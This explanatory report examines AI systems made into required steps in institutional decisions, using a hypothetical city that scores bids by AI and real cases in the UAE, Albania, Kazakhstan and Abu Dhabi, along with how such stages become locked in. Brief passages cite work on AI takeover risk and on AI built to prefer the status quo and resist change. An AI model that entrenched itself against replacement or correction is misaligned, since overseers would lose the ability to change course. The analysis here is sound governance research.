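# AI Systems as Required Steps in Institutional Decisions, and the Risk of Lock-in

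## What is a required AI stage, and what does it mean for one to be locked in?

A required AI stage is a step in an institution's procedure that an AI system performs and that a decision must pass through to be valid or to avoid a penalty or delay. Some governments, companies and software protocols have begun to create such steps, as advisory seats, board votes or reviews that a claim must pass. The terms used to discuss them come from administrative law, IT procurement, the psychology of automation and the study of the very long term. Their meanings differ between fields, and "lock-in" causes the most confusion.

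### A city that scores its bids

Suppose a city ordinance bars the city from signing any large contract until an AI system has read and scored each bid. A panel of officials then picks the winner. The scoring is a required stage, and the requirement is *formal* because it is set out in a written rule. The panel makes an *override* when it picks a bid that did not get the top score. If panel members accept a score that the documents in front of them plainly contradict, they show *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence that should lead them to reject it.

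Suppose that ten years later, the officials who used to compare bids by hand have retired or lost the skill. This is *deskilling*. The audit office and the regular bidders have built their own software around the score. The *switching cost* is everything the city would have to do to replace the system, which includes paying for new software, retraining people, validating the new scores and amending the ordinance. The council originally picked this supplier because it offered a free trial in the right month, and the lasting effect of that accident on today's choices is *path dependence*. Firms that score well lobby to keep the scoring, and amending the ordinance requires a two-thirds majority. *Entrenchment* covers both the interests that have grown up around the rule and the formal hurdle to changing it.

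How firmly the AI stage is locked in depends largely on how the ordinance is drafted. The ordinance can name version 3.2 of the system, which is a *static reference*, or whatever version is current, which is a *dynamic reference*. A careful council might also have included a *fallback procedure*, under which three officials score the bids by hand whenever the system is absent, suspended or removed, and a *sunset clause*, under which the ordinance lapses after five years unless the council renews it. Both provisions preserve *option value*, the value of being able to change course after learning more.

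The system does not have to be sophisticated. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which governs such systems in Canada's federal institutions, covers any technology that assists or replaces human judgment, including simple rule-based programs. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* adds that showing an officer a score or recommendation during the process is enough to bring a system within scope. By that standard, the city's scoring would count as part of the decision, even though five people sign the award.

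### Four strengths of requirement

The mildest ordinance would require the panel to consult the system but leave the panel free to decide as it likes afterwards. Even a mild requirement can have legal consequences. In *Roquette Frères v Council* (1980), the European Court of Justice considered a duty to consult the European Parliament, whose formal powers were then minimal, as the Penguin Companion to European Union notes in its entry *Isoglucose case*. The Court held that a measure adopted without due consultation was void, and that merely asking for an opinion did not count as consultation. European Generation's *45 Years Since Roquette Frères v Council (C-138/79)* describes consultation after that ruling as a condition of the act's validity. By the same logic, an award made without consulting the score could be void, even if every panel member would have ignored the score. The parallel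 is imperfect because the Court's reason was democratic. It held that the people should take part in power through their assembly, and a scoring program doesn't represent the people.

A stronger ordinance would make the panel follow the system's advice or explain why it did not. The panel could still reject the advice, but doing so would take more effort and expose it to scrutiny. Something similar already happens in workplaces. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a study of what workers need from AI systems in different roles, includes the remark, "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team."

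Or the ordinance could require the system's approval. An AI can approve what a human proposes, though people usually picture the reverse. *Toward a Human-AI Task Tensor* (2025) sets out twenty ways to divide authority over a task, ten with a human decision-maker and ten with the roles reversed. When the decision-maker is human, the AI may offer low, medium or high decision support, its approval may be required, or it may hold a veto. If the system doesn't respond, the contract stops when its approval is required but goes through when it only holds a veto.

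Finally, the system could vote as a sixth member of the panel. This may give it less power than approval would, even though it looks like the most dramatic of the four arrangements, because five officials who agree can always outvote it.

*Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026), a paper on software design, offers notation that shows which part of a decision each requirement affects. It describes a decision point as a triple *d* = (*X*, *I*, *J*), where *X* is the set of open options, *I* is the available information, and *J* is the criterion for judging the options. A decider is any rule δ: *I* → *X* that goes from information to a choice. In the award decision, a duty to consult the system adds its score to *I*. A duty to follow the score or explain departing from it also changes *J* in effect, because departing now has a downside. Requiring the system's approval shrinks *X*, since the panel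 can no longer choose a bid that the system has refused. Giving the system a vote makes it part of δ.

Whether an AI stage is required doesn't depend on how much of the thinking the machine does. *The Algorithmic State Architecture (ASA)* (Engin, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2025) offers a rough measure of the machine's share. It distinguishes governance *through* algorithms, where humans hold primary agency and software carries out bounded tasks, from governance *with* algorithms, a partnership, and governance *by* algorithms, where much of the agency moves to the system. An automated tax calculation involves little machine agency, yet it is a required stage if a statute makes the assessment invalid without it. A program that sets police patrols on its own involves much more, but it isn't required if the police chief is free to switch it off. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026)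 makes the underlying point that an organisation's rules can give authority to a machine's outputs, even though the machine doesn't hold authority in the way a human office-holder does.

### Where the requirement is written

*Defining AI-Native Systems* distinguishes between who decides and who may change the decider. Who may change the decider depends largely on where the requirement is written.

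The city's ordinance is an example of law or regulation. The council can amend it, and courts enforce it after the fact. The panel can physically sign a contract without a score, but a losing bidder could then sue. A rule can also govern an AI stage without requiring one. For example, the version of the Canadian directive that followed the April 2023 text requires a human to make the final decision where the impact is high, but it does not require a department to use an AI system at all.

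A company's charter or bylaws can contain the same requirement. If the city owns a housing company whose bylaws require an AI score before any land purchase, the rule can be changed by whoever can amend the bylaws, and residents may never learn about it.

The remaining place is the code or technical standard of a shared protocol. Suppose forty towns share a procurement platform that issues a contract number only after it receives a score file. No court needs to enforce this requirement, because without the file there is no contract. Business software already contains this mechanism. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes a design for controlling AI systems inside companies in which each requested action gets one of three results: Allow, Deny or Approve. Approve suspends the action until a person in the organisation consents. Replacing that person with an AI reviewer would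 require only a small software change, even though it would be a large change for the institution.

Code can also impose requirements that nobody voted for. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) cites an older finding that in hand-coded government systems, discretion that officials once exercised case by case moves into the software. A programmer who marks the score field as mandatory in practice makes a rule for forty towns. A town that doesn't want the rule has to either leave the platform or persuade the maintainers to change it.

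### Formal and practical requirements

A requirement is *practical* when no rule demands the step but the institution can no longer work without it. If the council repealed its ordinance but the procurement office had only two clerks left for four hundred bids, the scoring would continue. If an ordinance demands a score that the panel files unread, the requirement is only formal, and the city could drop the score without affecting its decisions.

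Tran's *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of the literature on national control over AI, describes the practical kind of lock-in at the level of a state, where a government can keep full legal jurisdiction over a service but have no workable way to change its provider without disrupting delivery. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same problem in organisations that have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but no alternative to it. It adds that this outcome can be avoided through independent fallback systems, staff who retain the skill, and tested transition procedures.

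An institution can identify both kinds of requirement by asking which decisions it could not lawfully make if the system suddenly became unavailable, and which it could not make in practice. The two lists will often differ. Removing a legal requirement takes a change to the rule, while removing a practical one takes people and equipment.

The test gives some odd results for the four strengths. Without a fallback procedure, losing the system could halt every large contract in the city even if the rule only requires officials to consult it. Losing it would also halt them if the rule requires its approval, but not if the system only has a veto. If the system has a vote, losing it may not halt them either, provided the five officials still make a quorum. The system's power over the content of decisions is therefore a poor guide to the damage its absence would do.

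Canada's directive requires departments to have recovery strategies and continuity plans in case a higher-impact system is unavailable. These plans may not work when they are needed.

An institution can fail the test without being locked in. If a city could make no awards tomorrow without its AI system, but could have a good replacement running in six weeks, it depends on the system and is still able to leave it.

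### What "locked in" means

The European Commission's *Against lock-in* (2013), a policy paper on how public bodies buy IT, describes an authority as locked in when it cannot easily change provider at the end of its contract because other providers lack essential information about the system. The paper cites a 2011 survey of 244 procuring authorities. At least 40% thought that changing would cost too much because many other systems used the same data, and 25% feared that they could not transfer their information. The survey recorded officials' expectations rather than attempted moves, but such expectations are enough to stop an authority from trying.

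*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), written by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman and published by Forethought, uses a different definition. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. Finnveden shortened this to "predictable stability" in an interview with the newsletter Future Matters. The probabilities are those an extremely well-informed observer would assign, so merely believing that something is permanent does not lock it in. The paper is about a much larger question than city contracts, namely whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that humans can do, would make it feasible to fix institutions and values for millions of years.

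Finnveden and colleagues considered and rejected a definition closer to the everyday one. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), speaks of lock-in when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". To apply this definition, one must say who is unable to make the change. Finnveden objects that designers could build AI systems to prefer things as they are, in which case it makes little sense to draw a sharp line between not wanting to change and not being able to. They admit that their own definition does not distinguish a society that rashly fixed its first guess from one that has thought hard, remains open to argument and is unlikely to change its mind.

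Costly exit and predictable stability can occur separately. Suppose leaving the supplier would cost the city €30 million, and the council has already approved the money. Exit is expensive, but the arrangement will be gone in two years. Now suppose the council could drop the scoring with a single vote and at little expense, but everyone likes it and will continue to like it. The scoring is then stable in Finnveden et al.'s sense, although a procurement officer wouldn't consider the city trapped.

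For institutions, it makes sense to take something from each. An arrangement is locked in when it will very probably persist even if a better one is available, because leaving costs too much or because nobody has the power to leave. People who stay because they are content with a good system are not locked in, and even a ruinous cost of leaving creates lock-in only if it will keep people from leaving. For a city, the relevant period is a decade or two rather than a million years. But Finnveden's objection to Ord still applies at this shorter scale. If the officials who would have to recognise a better system judge every system by how closely it matches the current scores, it is hard to tell whether they are unwilling to leave or unable to.

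Lock-in is also a stricter condition than path dependence. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats lock-in as the severe form of path dependence, in which a past choice makes the alternatives effectively unavailable. The free trial made the city's supplier more likely to win the next contract, but it did not by itself make the supplier irreplaceable.

### Four things that can be locked in

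A city described as "locked in to AI" could be stuck with one version of a model, one supplier, the AI stage itself, or the standards and values that the stage applies. It can be stuck with one of these and still be free to change the others.

The model version can be locked in even when other parts of the stage are not. The ordinance names version 3.2, and naming another takes a two-thirds majority, which nobody can assemble. The developer has published the model, so a dozen firms can run it. The council sets its own weights for price and quality each spring, and a separate clause lets it suspend the scoring by simple majority and return to scoring by hand. When a better version appears, the city cannot use it, and giving up AI scoring would be easier than upgrading.

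An institution can also be locked in to a supplier without being locked in to a particular system. The ordinance requires only "an AI system", and new versions arrive every few months, but they all come from one firm, which holds ten years of bid records in a format no rival can read. Tran lists what leaving a cloud provider may involve: rewriting applications for a new interface, moving large datasets, replacing the identity and monitoring services, redoing the work of adapting models, and retraining staff. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), an article on AI in government agencies, warns that vendors may deliberately design for this. Supplier lock-in can also get written into tenders. According to the European Commission, between 16% and 36% of invitations to tender, depending on the sample, referred to a brand name, and locked-in buyers did so because they knew too little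 about their own system to describe it any other way. The Commission put the yearly loss at €1.1 billion, assuming that twice as many suppliers would bid if tenders didn't name brands.

A required AI stage can be locked in even when everything inside it can change. Four suppliers compete every two years to provide the city's bid-scoring system, the versions change, and the council debates the weights in public. But bidders know that a machine will read their bids, so they now submit thousands of pages of structured data, which no human committee could get through before the deadline. An incoming council that distrusts the scoring may find that it can change any part of the stage but can't remove it. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) addresses this kind of persistence, arguing that AI-mediated administration, even with oversight procedures, may leave behind durable capacities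 that later governments inherit, learn and exploit.

An AI stage's standards and values can outlast everything else about it. Suppose the council abolishes the stage, dismisses the supplier and hires enough people to read the bids. The new committee needs a scoring sheet, so it copies the old weights, which happen to give a quarter of the points for previous work with the city. Bidders have built their firms around those weights, and every appeal compares the new awards with the old ones, so the preference for incumbents remains after the software is gone. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* raises a related worry, that opaque AI systems can provide cover for value choices that belong in the democratic process. If no councillor chose to favour incumbents, and nobody outside the supplier knew that the scores did so, people may not realise there is anything to repeal.

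## Which governments and company boards have given an AI system a formal place?

The United Arab Emirates and Albania have each announced a place for an AI system in their cabinet. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund and IHC, an Abu Dhabi conglomerate, have each announced one on their board. AI systems are also used in routine casework, such as reviewing American Medicare claims and in Chinese courts, but they are not called ministers or directors there. In Albania and Kazakhstan, the AI system's title implies more authority than the law seems to allow, and no published account shows any of the four systems determining the outcome of a decision.

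### The United Arab Emirates: an adviser on every board

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates and ruler of Dubai, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the Cabinet from January 2026, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle with focus on foreign trade*. The system would also join the Ministerial Development Council, a committee of ministers, and the board of every federal entity and government company. Its tasks were to support decisions, analyse them in real time, give technical advice and make the resulting policies more efficient.

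Sheikh Mohammed cited the President's approval for the reshuffle as a whole, but no law, decree or Cabinet resolution for the AI system, so its position is hard to define. Allowing an advisory member to speak doesn't oblige the board to hear it before acting. Nothing in the announcement makes a decision void if it is taken without the system's advice. In *Roquette Frères*, the duty to consult had force because failing to consult made the decision void. Under the announcement's terms, ministers and directors can ignore the advice, and they can presumably meet without the system if it is down.

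Little evidence shows what the system has done since January 2026. *National Artificial Intelligence System*, an official topic page from Abu Dhabi Media Office, describes it in the present tense as an advisory member of all these boards. *UAE puts AI transformation at the heart of government*, an article in the trade newsletter Middle East AI News, calls it "deployed" since January. The publisher labels that article as written and edited with AI assistance. Neither source names a specific meeting, board or piece of advice.

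More is known about a second system, the "Cabinet AI Advisor", which the UAE Cabinet launched on 2 September 2026. Its 32 specialised AI assistants assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each subject that comes before the Cabinet, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and draw up recommendations from "an approved set of inputs and sources", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*. The National's *Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid announces AI curriculum for all schools in UAE* (2026) adds that the system links new topics to past Cabinet decisions. Whoever approves the inputs therefore has a good deal of influence over what ministers read, but the government has not named that person or body.

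The official account of the launch does not mention the National AI System. The Advisor could be the same project under another name, or a separate one. Middle East AI News connects the two and describes the seats on federal boards as an extension of successful Cabinet trials. The only source it gives for the trials is the government's announcements.

Ministers seem free to depart from the Advisor's recommendations. In *Emirati experts* (2026), a report by the state news agency WAM, the agentic AI specialist Mohammed Alketbi stressed that such systems would not replace ministerial judgement or accountability. But he was speaking as a member of a national experts' programme, not quoting a rule. A separate scheme, the Agentic AI for UAE Government Project, has a track for policy work whose stated principle is "human leads, AI enables", according to Middle East AI News.

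Ministers still have an incentive to follow the Advisor's recommendations. In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed set out a plan to move half of government sectors and services within two years to agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out a series of actions on their own. Under the plan, the government will assess ministers and directors general on their ability to adopt the change and their speed in doing so, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. A minister who often sets the Advisor's recommendations aside breaks no published rule, but might reasonably wonder how that will look in the assessment.

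At the September meeting, the Cabinet also approved a system for issuing its decisions, which may matter more than any seat given to an AI system. It uses agentic AI and the Cabinet AI Advisor, and is meant to ensure continuity and speed. If Cabinet decisions could take effect only through this platform, the UAE would have a required AI stage at the top of its government, and an outage would stop decisions from being issued. If the platform only helps officials draft and circulate texts, they could go back to doing that by hand. The government has published only one sentence about the system, and it is consistent with either possibility.

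Soon after the April announcement, the UAE renamed its Ministerial Development Council the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. The council reviews policies, legislation and strategies from federal bodies and makes recommendations to the Cabinet, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*. In May the government introduced its first AI agents, for tax auditing, procurement, customer service and technical support, and in June it created an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, according to The National's *UAE unveils AI and data authority to create 'faster and smarter' government* (2026).

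The UAE Cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November 2026. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026) lists targets that include cutting the time government operations take by at least half and improving the "quality and accuracy" of outputs by 90%, but gives no indication of how quality and accuracy would be measured. In April, the plan was for half of government to adopt AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making". That half is now to adopt models "supported by" AI, which may be a retreat or only looser drafting.

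The strategy comes with a shared platform, FedAI, whose gateway gives federal bodies a single point of access to AI systems. The Cabinet has also instructed all federal bodies to connect their services to Mira, an AI agent through which the public will deal with the government from March 2027. This instruction has deadlines, while no published evidence shows a similar instruction for the National AI System. It covers how people reach a service and does not let Mira decide their applications. But an office that closes its other channels once Mira is running would depend on it in practice, regardless of the formal rule.

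### Albania: a minister without a ministry

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the Albanian government's online services portal. On 11 September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a member of his new cabinet. It would manage and award all public tenders, according to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), from the law firm Akin Gump's tracker, describes its main task as assessing each submission independently. Rama's plan would have gone beyond all four strengths of requirement, since each leaves a human decision-maker somewhere and his plan seemed to leave none.

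The decree that President Bajram Begaj signed the following day was much more modest. It appointed Rama prime minister, and its Article 2 gave him "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence 'Diella'" (quoted in Euronews Albania, *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*). The President's office described this as a specific function for the prime minister, which the Socialist Party had proposed (Euronews Albania, *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*). When journalists asked Begaj whether the arrangement was unconstitutional, he stopped short of calling it a ministerial post (CP24, 2025).

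Begaj's later decree naming sixteen ministers left Diella out, and the Albanian Government's own list of the cabinet mentions the system only in the entry for Rama. This is because Article 100 of the constitution, as interpreted in DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person who can deliberate, vote and bear responsibility. The legal expert Sokol Hazizaj told DW that the idea of an AI minister had no basis in the constitution. Two weeks after the announcement, Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a German research and advocacy group, similarly wrote in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that Diella was "not really part of the government".

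Rama relied on this interpretation in parliament. He asked the chamber to give Diella the floor during his own speaking time, arguing that the decree included it "as part of my responsibility", according to the speech published by the Albanian Government. The opposition protested, and the session ended after 25 minutes. Parliament then approved the cabinet's programme with 82 votes out of 140 while the opposition boycotted the vote (Fortune, 2025). Approving a government programme does not change procurement law, so the vote gave Diella no power over tenders either. The opposition leader Sali Berisha said his party would take the decree to the Constitutional Court, according to Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional*.

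Nothing published up to November 2026 indicates that Diella has decided a tender, and the government's statements suggest that it has not. In October 2025 the IT specialist Besmir Semanaj told DW that Diella was "just a chatbot". In February 2026 he said there was still no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker, according to Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026). A month later Rama called AI-based procurement an objective that Albania should complete in 2027, as part of its bid to join the European Union, according to NOA's *Anëtarësimi në BE/ Rama* (2026). His economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, also spoke of bringing AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, in the Media and Information Agency's undated *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. An unannounced trial remains possible, but Rama has good reason to advertise a first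 success, and he has kept describing the system as something for the future.

He did so again in November 2026, when the government presented a new model of centralised procurement. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella would manage a virtual file for each business so that firms no longer had to collect paperwork for every bid. 24-ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* transcribes the government's scripted video for the occasion, which credits Diella with more than three million interactions on e-Albania and help with over 160,000 documents. Neither figure concerns tenders, and the video presents procurement as a newly assigned task.

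Rama also announced a second system, Gjoni, which would "soon appear" and focus on a range of procurement processes. Albeu reported that Rama said people with concerns would be able to follow the process and check it manually, and that he admitted this was "contrary to what was said at the beginning". He expected losing bidders to want to check every page at first.

Manual auditing is a concession, since an auditor can find that an award was wrong after it has been made. The main gap is that Rama did not say which official, if any, could override the system beforehand. He also did not say what happens to a tender when Diella or Gjoni is unavailable. An outage now would leave Albanians without a chatbot. Under the new model, it could stop firms from bidding if their files exist only in Diella, even if human officials still make every award. In that case, firms would depend on Diella because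 of the filing system, which hardly anyone has discussed, rather than because of the AI minister's role.

In December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption court ordered house arrest and other measures against senior officials of the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI), which built and runs Diella. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which relays an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. The authorities have ordered the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million. Prosecutors have charged AKSHI's director and deputy director, but by August 2026 no indictment had followed and the investigation was continuing.

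Diella's own development is not among the suspect tenders, so the case is not evidence that anyone has tampered with it. The case still matters to Rama's promise of "100% incorruptible" tenders because, even without a panel awarding contracts, people set the scoring criteria, supply the data and install the updates. Those people would work for, or answer to, an agency whose leadership is accused of selling contracts. Semanaj complained to DW that the public does not know what data Diella relies on or who is responsible for maintaining it.

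In a separate lawsuit, the actor Anila Bisha is suing over the use of her likeness for Diella. She says she signed a contract in December 2024 for the e-Albania chatbot to use her image and voice for one year, and that nobody told her about the cabinet role. She is seeking €1 million from the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, the company that helped produce the avatar, and Rama. The government says the claim has no basis. Shehu reported that Bisha also asked the Administrative Court to suspend the use of her likeness until it rules, with a hearing set for 23 February 2026. A suspension would affect only the avatar, and the software could continue with a different face, but the case is a reminder that an institution can lose a system for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

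### Kazakhstan: a director with a vote

Samruk-Kazyna is the fund that holds the Kazakh state's stakes in the country's largest companies. In October 2025 it presented SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to Kazakhstan's president as a "digital independent member of the Board of Directors with voting rights". According to Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025), SKAI is built on the Kazakh language model Alem LLM and draws on the board's decisions since 2008 and other fund documents. It runs in a closed system on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies.

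The fund has since treated the seat as more than a publicity title. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, from its 2025 reporting, gives the number of board members as eight but lists only seven people, so the total is right only if SKAI counts. SKAI's joining date is 26 September 2025. The fund also reports four independent directors, all human, so it no longer counts SKAI as independent, as the October announcement did. That makes sense, because SKAI is housed at a subsidiary and draws its knowledge from the board's own files, and a human with similar ties would struggle to qualify as independent.

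But Kazakhstan's Law on Joint-Stock Companies allows only natural persons to be directors. According to its report, the fund's criteria for selecting its board follow that law, and neither the report nor the October announcement mentions an exemption for SKAI. The government elects the board as sole shareholder, but that power doesn't by itself let it elect something the law bars from being a director. Unless a special rule applies, SKAI is probably only an adviser in law, although it is called a director, and its "vote" would be an opinion that may be recorded in the minutes but shouldn't be counted.

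This matters in ordinary meetings. Suppose that a quorum is half of the board, or four members out of eight. Three people and SKAI can then hold a valid meeting only if SKAI counts towards the quorum. Or suppose that all seven people attend and split four to three. If SKAI votes with the minority, the result is a tie. The prime minister chairs this board and, if the chair has a casting vote, would then decide the matter instead of the human majority. If an even number of people attended and split equally, SKAI's vote would break the tie, and anyone who disliked the outcome could readily argue that the resolution was void.

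Votes outside meetings raise a different problem. Boards often decide by absentee ballot, which each member fills in and signs, so somebody would have to sign for SKAI. Somebody also has to give it the papers, phrase the question and start the program. A language model may answer differently when the question is reworded, or even when the wording stays the same. If a member of staff runs the question twice and gets a yes and a no, that person decides SKAI's vote by choosing between them. Under company law, directors are generally expected to do their job personally rather than delegate it, and it is hard to see how SKAI could meet that condition. The fund's published descriptions do not cover quorum, absentee ballots or delegation.

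SKAI's absence should do little harm. Seven people are enough for a quorum on an eight-member board, so the fund can keep making decisions without it. The humans can also outvote it whenever they agree.

*Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025) is the one detailed account of SKAI at work. It describes SKAI as taking part with voting rights and as able to produce recommendations and decisions on each agenda item. At the meeting, SKAI reported that purchases from Kazakh producers had risen by 75% compared with the same nine months of 2024, to 721 billion tenge, under 7,227 contracts with 497 producers. The 2024 figures given for comparison were 411 billion tenge and 414 contracts with 516 producers. It is odd to have fewer contracts than producers, and the number may be an error by the model or the press office. SKAI's contribution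 was a routine progress report that a company secretary could have given, and the account mentions no vote by SKAI.

In its own report, the fund counts 21 board meetings and 79 matters for all of 2025 but doesn't say how anyone voted. SKAI may have voted on some of these matters in the last three months of the year. If it did, the fund has not said how it voted or whether its vote changed any outcome.

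### What company law lets a board require

In February 2024, IHC appointed Aiden Insight, a system from the Abu Dhabi technology company G42, as a non-voting observer on its board. A board observer can receive the papers, attend and comment, but does not count towards a quorum and cannot pass or block a resolution. The appointment therefore does not raise the question of whether a director must be human. The directors do not have to wait for an observer's comments, so the seat alone does not make consulting the system a required step. The board could make it one by resolving not to vote on an acquisition until the system has commented.

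How far a company could go beyond that depends on where it is registered. In Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, section 141 of the General Corporation Law requires every director to be a natural person. Board committees must consist of directors, so an AI system cannot sit on the audit committee either. If a Delaware company made the same announcement as Samruk-Kazyna, only its seven human members would legally be directors.

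The same section allows directors to take advice. It protects those who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from officers, employees, committees or any other person whom the company chose with reasonable care and whose expertise the directors reasonably trust. A program is not a "person" in the ordinary sense, so a director who simply follows its output has a weaker claim to this protection than one who relies on a report that the finance chief prepared with its help, checked and presented. A careful company would therefore probably put a named human between the system and the board. Albania's President did roughly the same with Diella.

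Shareholders might try to make the AI analysis compulsory through a bylaw. In *CA, Inc. v. AFSCME* (2008), a case about reimbursing the costs of board elections, the Delaware Supreme Court held that bylaws may properly govern the process by which a board decides but may not commit directors to decisions that would breach their duties. A bylaw requiring the board to obtain an AI analysis before each acquisition and record its reasons for departing from it would probably be upheld, because it governs process, but one that forbids any acquisition the system has not approved looks much more like taking the decision away from the directors.

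The company's charter, or certificate of incorporation, can do more. Section 141 allows it to transfer powers of the board, though again only to a "person or persons". Another section of the same law lets a charter provision depend on facts outside the document, and a lawyer might argue that an AI score is such a fact. It is unclear whether a court would agree. If it did, stronger requirements would be more likely to go in the charter, where they would also be harder to remove. Shareholders can amend bylaws by themselves, whereas a charter amendment normally needs the board to propose it and the shareholders to approve it.

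British law is looser. The Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person and allows another company to fill a second seat. Parliament voted in 2015 to restrict this practice, but ministers had still not brought the change into force ten years later. Software still cannot be a director, because it is not a legal person.

British directors must also exercise independent judgment and reasonable care. They may take advice and delegate, but the courts expect them to keep supervising, and the Act has no equivalent of Delaware's general protection for reliance. But a director does not breach the duty of independent judgment by acting as the company's constitution authorises. The articles of a British company could therefore arguably make an AI system's refusal binding, although the directors would still owe the company their other duties, including care. The shareholders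 could also entrench the clause, so that repealing it takes more than the usual 75% vote. They could not make repeal impossible, because the Act always allows an amendment to which every shareholder agrees, so a sole shareholder could still remove the clause.

The table compares each case with the four strengths: a duty to consult, a duty to follow or explain, a required approval, and a vote. The UAE's two systems have separate rows because their relationship is unclear.

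| Case | Legal basis | Place among the four strengths | Can humans depart from the output? | If the system is absent | Known use by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE: National AI System | Announcement with the President's approval; no decree cited | Consultation at most; no stated duty to wait for advice | Yes, as far as published | Boards can presumably meet without it | Official claims of membership; no specific advice published |
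| UAE: Cabinet AI Advisor | Cabinet approval, September 2026 | Consultation, with recommendations on each subject | Apparently yes; no published rule | Not stated; depends partly on the new system for issuing decisions | Launched; no recommendation published |
| Albania: Diella | Article 2 of the decree appointing Rama, which gives him responsibility | Announced as sole decider, beyond all four; in law, none | Not defined; manual checks promised | Little effect on tenders now; could block bidding under the new model | Chatbot on e-Albania; no known tender decision |
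| Kazakhstan: SKAI | Listed as a board member; conflicts with the natural-person rule | Announced as a vote; in law, probably advice | Yes, by outvoting it | The seven human directors can still act | Presented procurement figures; no recorded vote |
| Abu Dhabi: Aiden Insight at IHC | Company appointment as observer | Below consultation, unless the board makes its comments compulsory | Yes | The board can act as usual | Appointed as observer; no vote to cast |

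## Why does a required stage become harder to remove with time?

Samruk-Kazyna could drop SKAI from its board now and lose little except some publicity. The systems in the UAE and Albania are also too new for much to depend on them. A stage that has run for ten years is usually harder to remove, even if the rule that created it hasn't changed. The imaginary city that scores its bids by AI shows how this can happen.

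### How the cost of leaving builds up

In the first year, the city's staff learn which kinds of bid the system handles badly and how to word a tender so that the scores come out sensibly. The IT department connects it to the payments system, then to the archive and the portal where losing bidders appeal. Each connection makes the scoring more useful, which gives the next office a reason to connect. A rival system would start without this knowledge or these connections, and a return to scoring by hand would need people whose skills have faded.

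Past investments of this kind keep producing benefits, and a better alternative may need massive new spending before it can produce more, according to *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson 2000). The political scientist Paul Pierson therefore advises against calling them sunk costs, which economists say should not affect today's choice because the money is gone either way. Something similar happened when US agencies first moved to cloud computing. Many became tied to a single vendor's products, which still limits their ability to switch, according to *AI in government* (Lewis 2026), a commentary for the Niskanen Center, an American think tank. Lewis gives no figures for how many agencies this affected or what it cost them.

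Other organisations also begin to use the city's score. A regional fund that pays for roads adds it to the grant form. The auditors put it on their checklist. An insurer uses it to price the guarantees that builders must buy, and the standard building contract cites it in the disputes clause. Each drafter saves effort by citing a number that already exists, but the city cannot amend the fund's form or the insurer's contract. Suppose twenty documents cite the score, each with a different owner, and each owner has a 90% chance of agreeing to a replacement within a year. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty agree in that year is about 12%. Credit ratings and LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark, spread through rules and contracts in much the same way.

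Some people also benefit from the scoring. The supplier earns a fee, the officials who run the system have built careers on it, and a councillor who faces criticism over an award can point to the score. Firms that score well win contracts and can spend part of the profit on defending the system. The people who would gain from its removal are harder to organise. A firm may not know that it lost a bid it should have won, and each taxpayer's share of the waste may be a few euros. As Pierson notes, people benefit from a favourable law whether or not they worked for it, so each of them has a reason to leave the work to others.

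Britain has over 1,500 public contracts for AI, worth a reported £3.35 billion, according to *AI and the Public Sector* (Mackenzie-Gray Scott, 2026), a paper for the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group. That figure measures spending, not dependence, and many of the contracts may be easy to end. But suppliers also influence what public bodies think they need, and a firm that sells bid scoring is unlikely to advise the city to stop scoring bids. Lewis observes that US federal agencies outsource most of their IT work and tend to let vendors define the problem as well.

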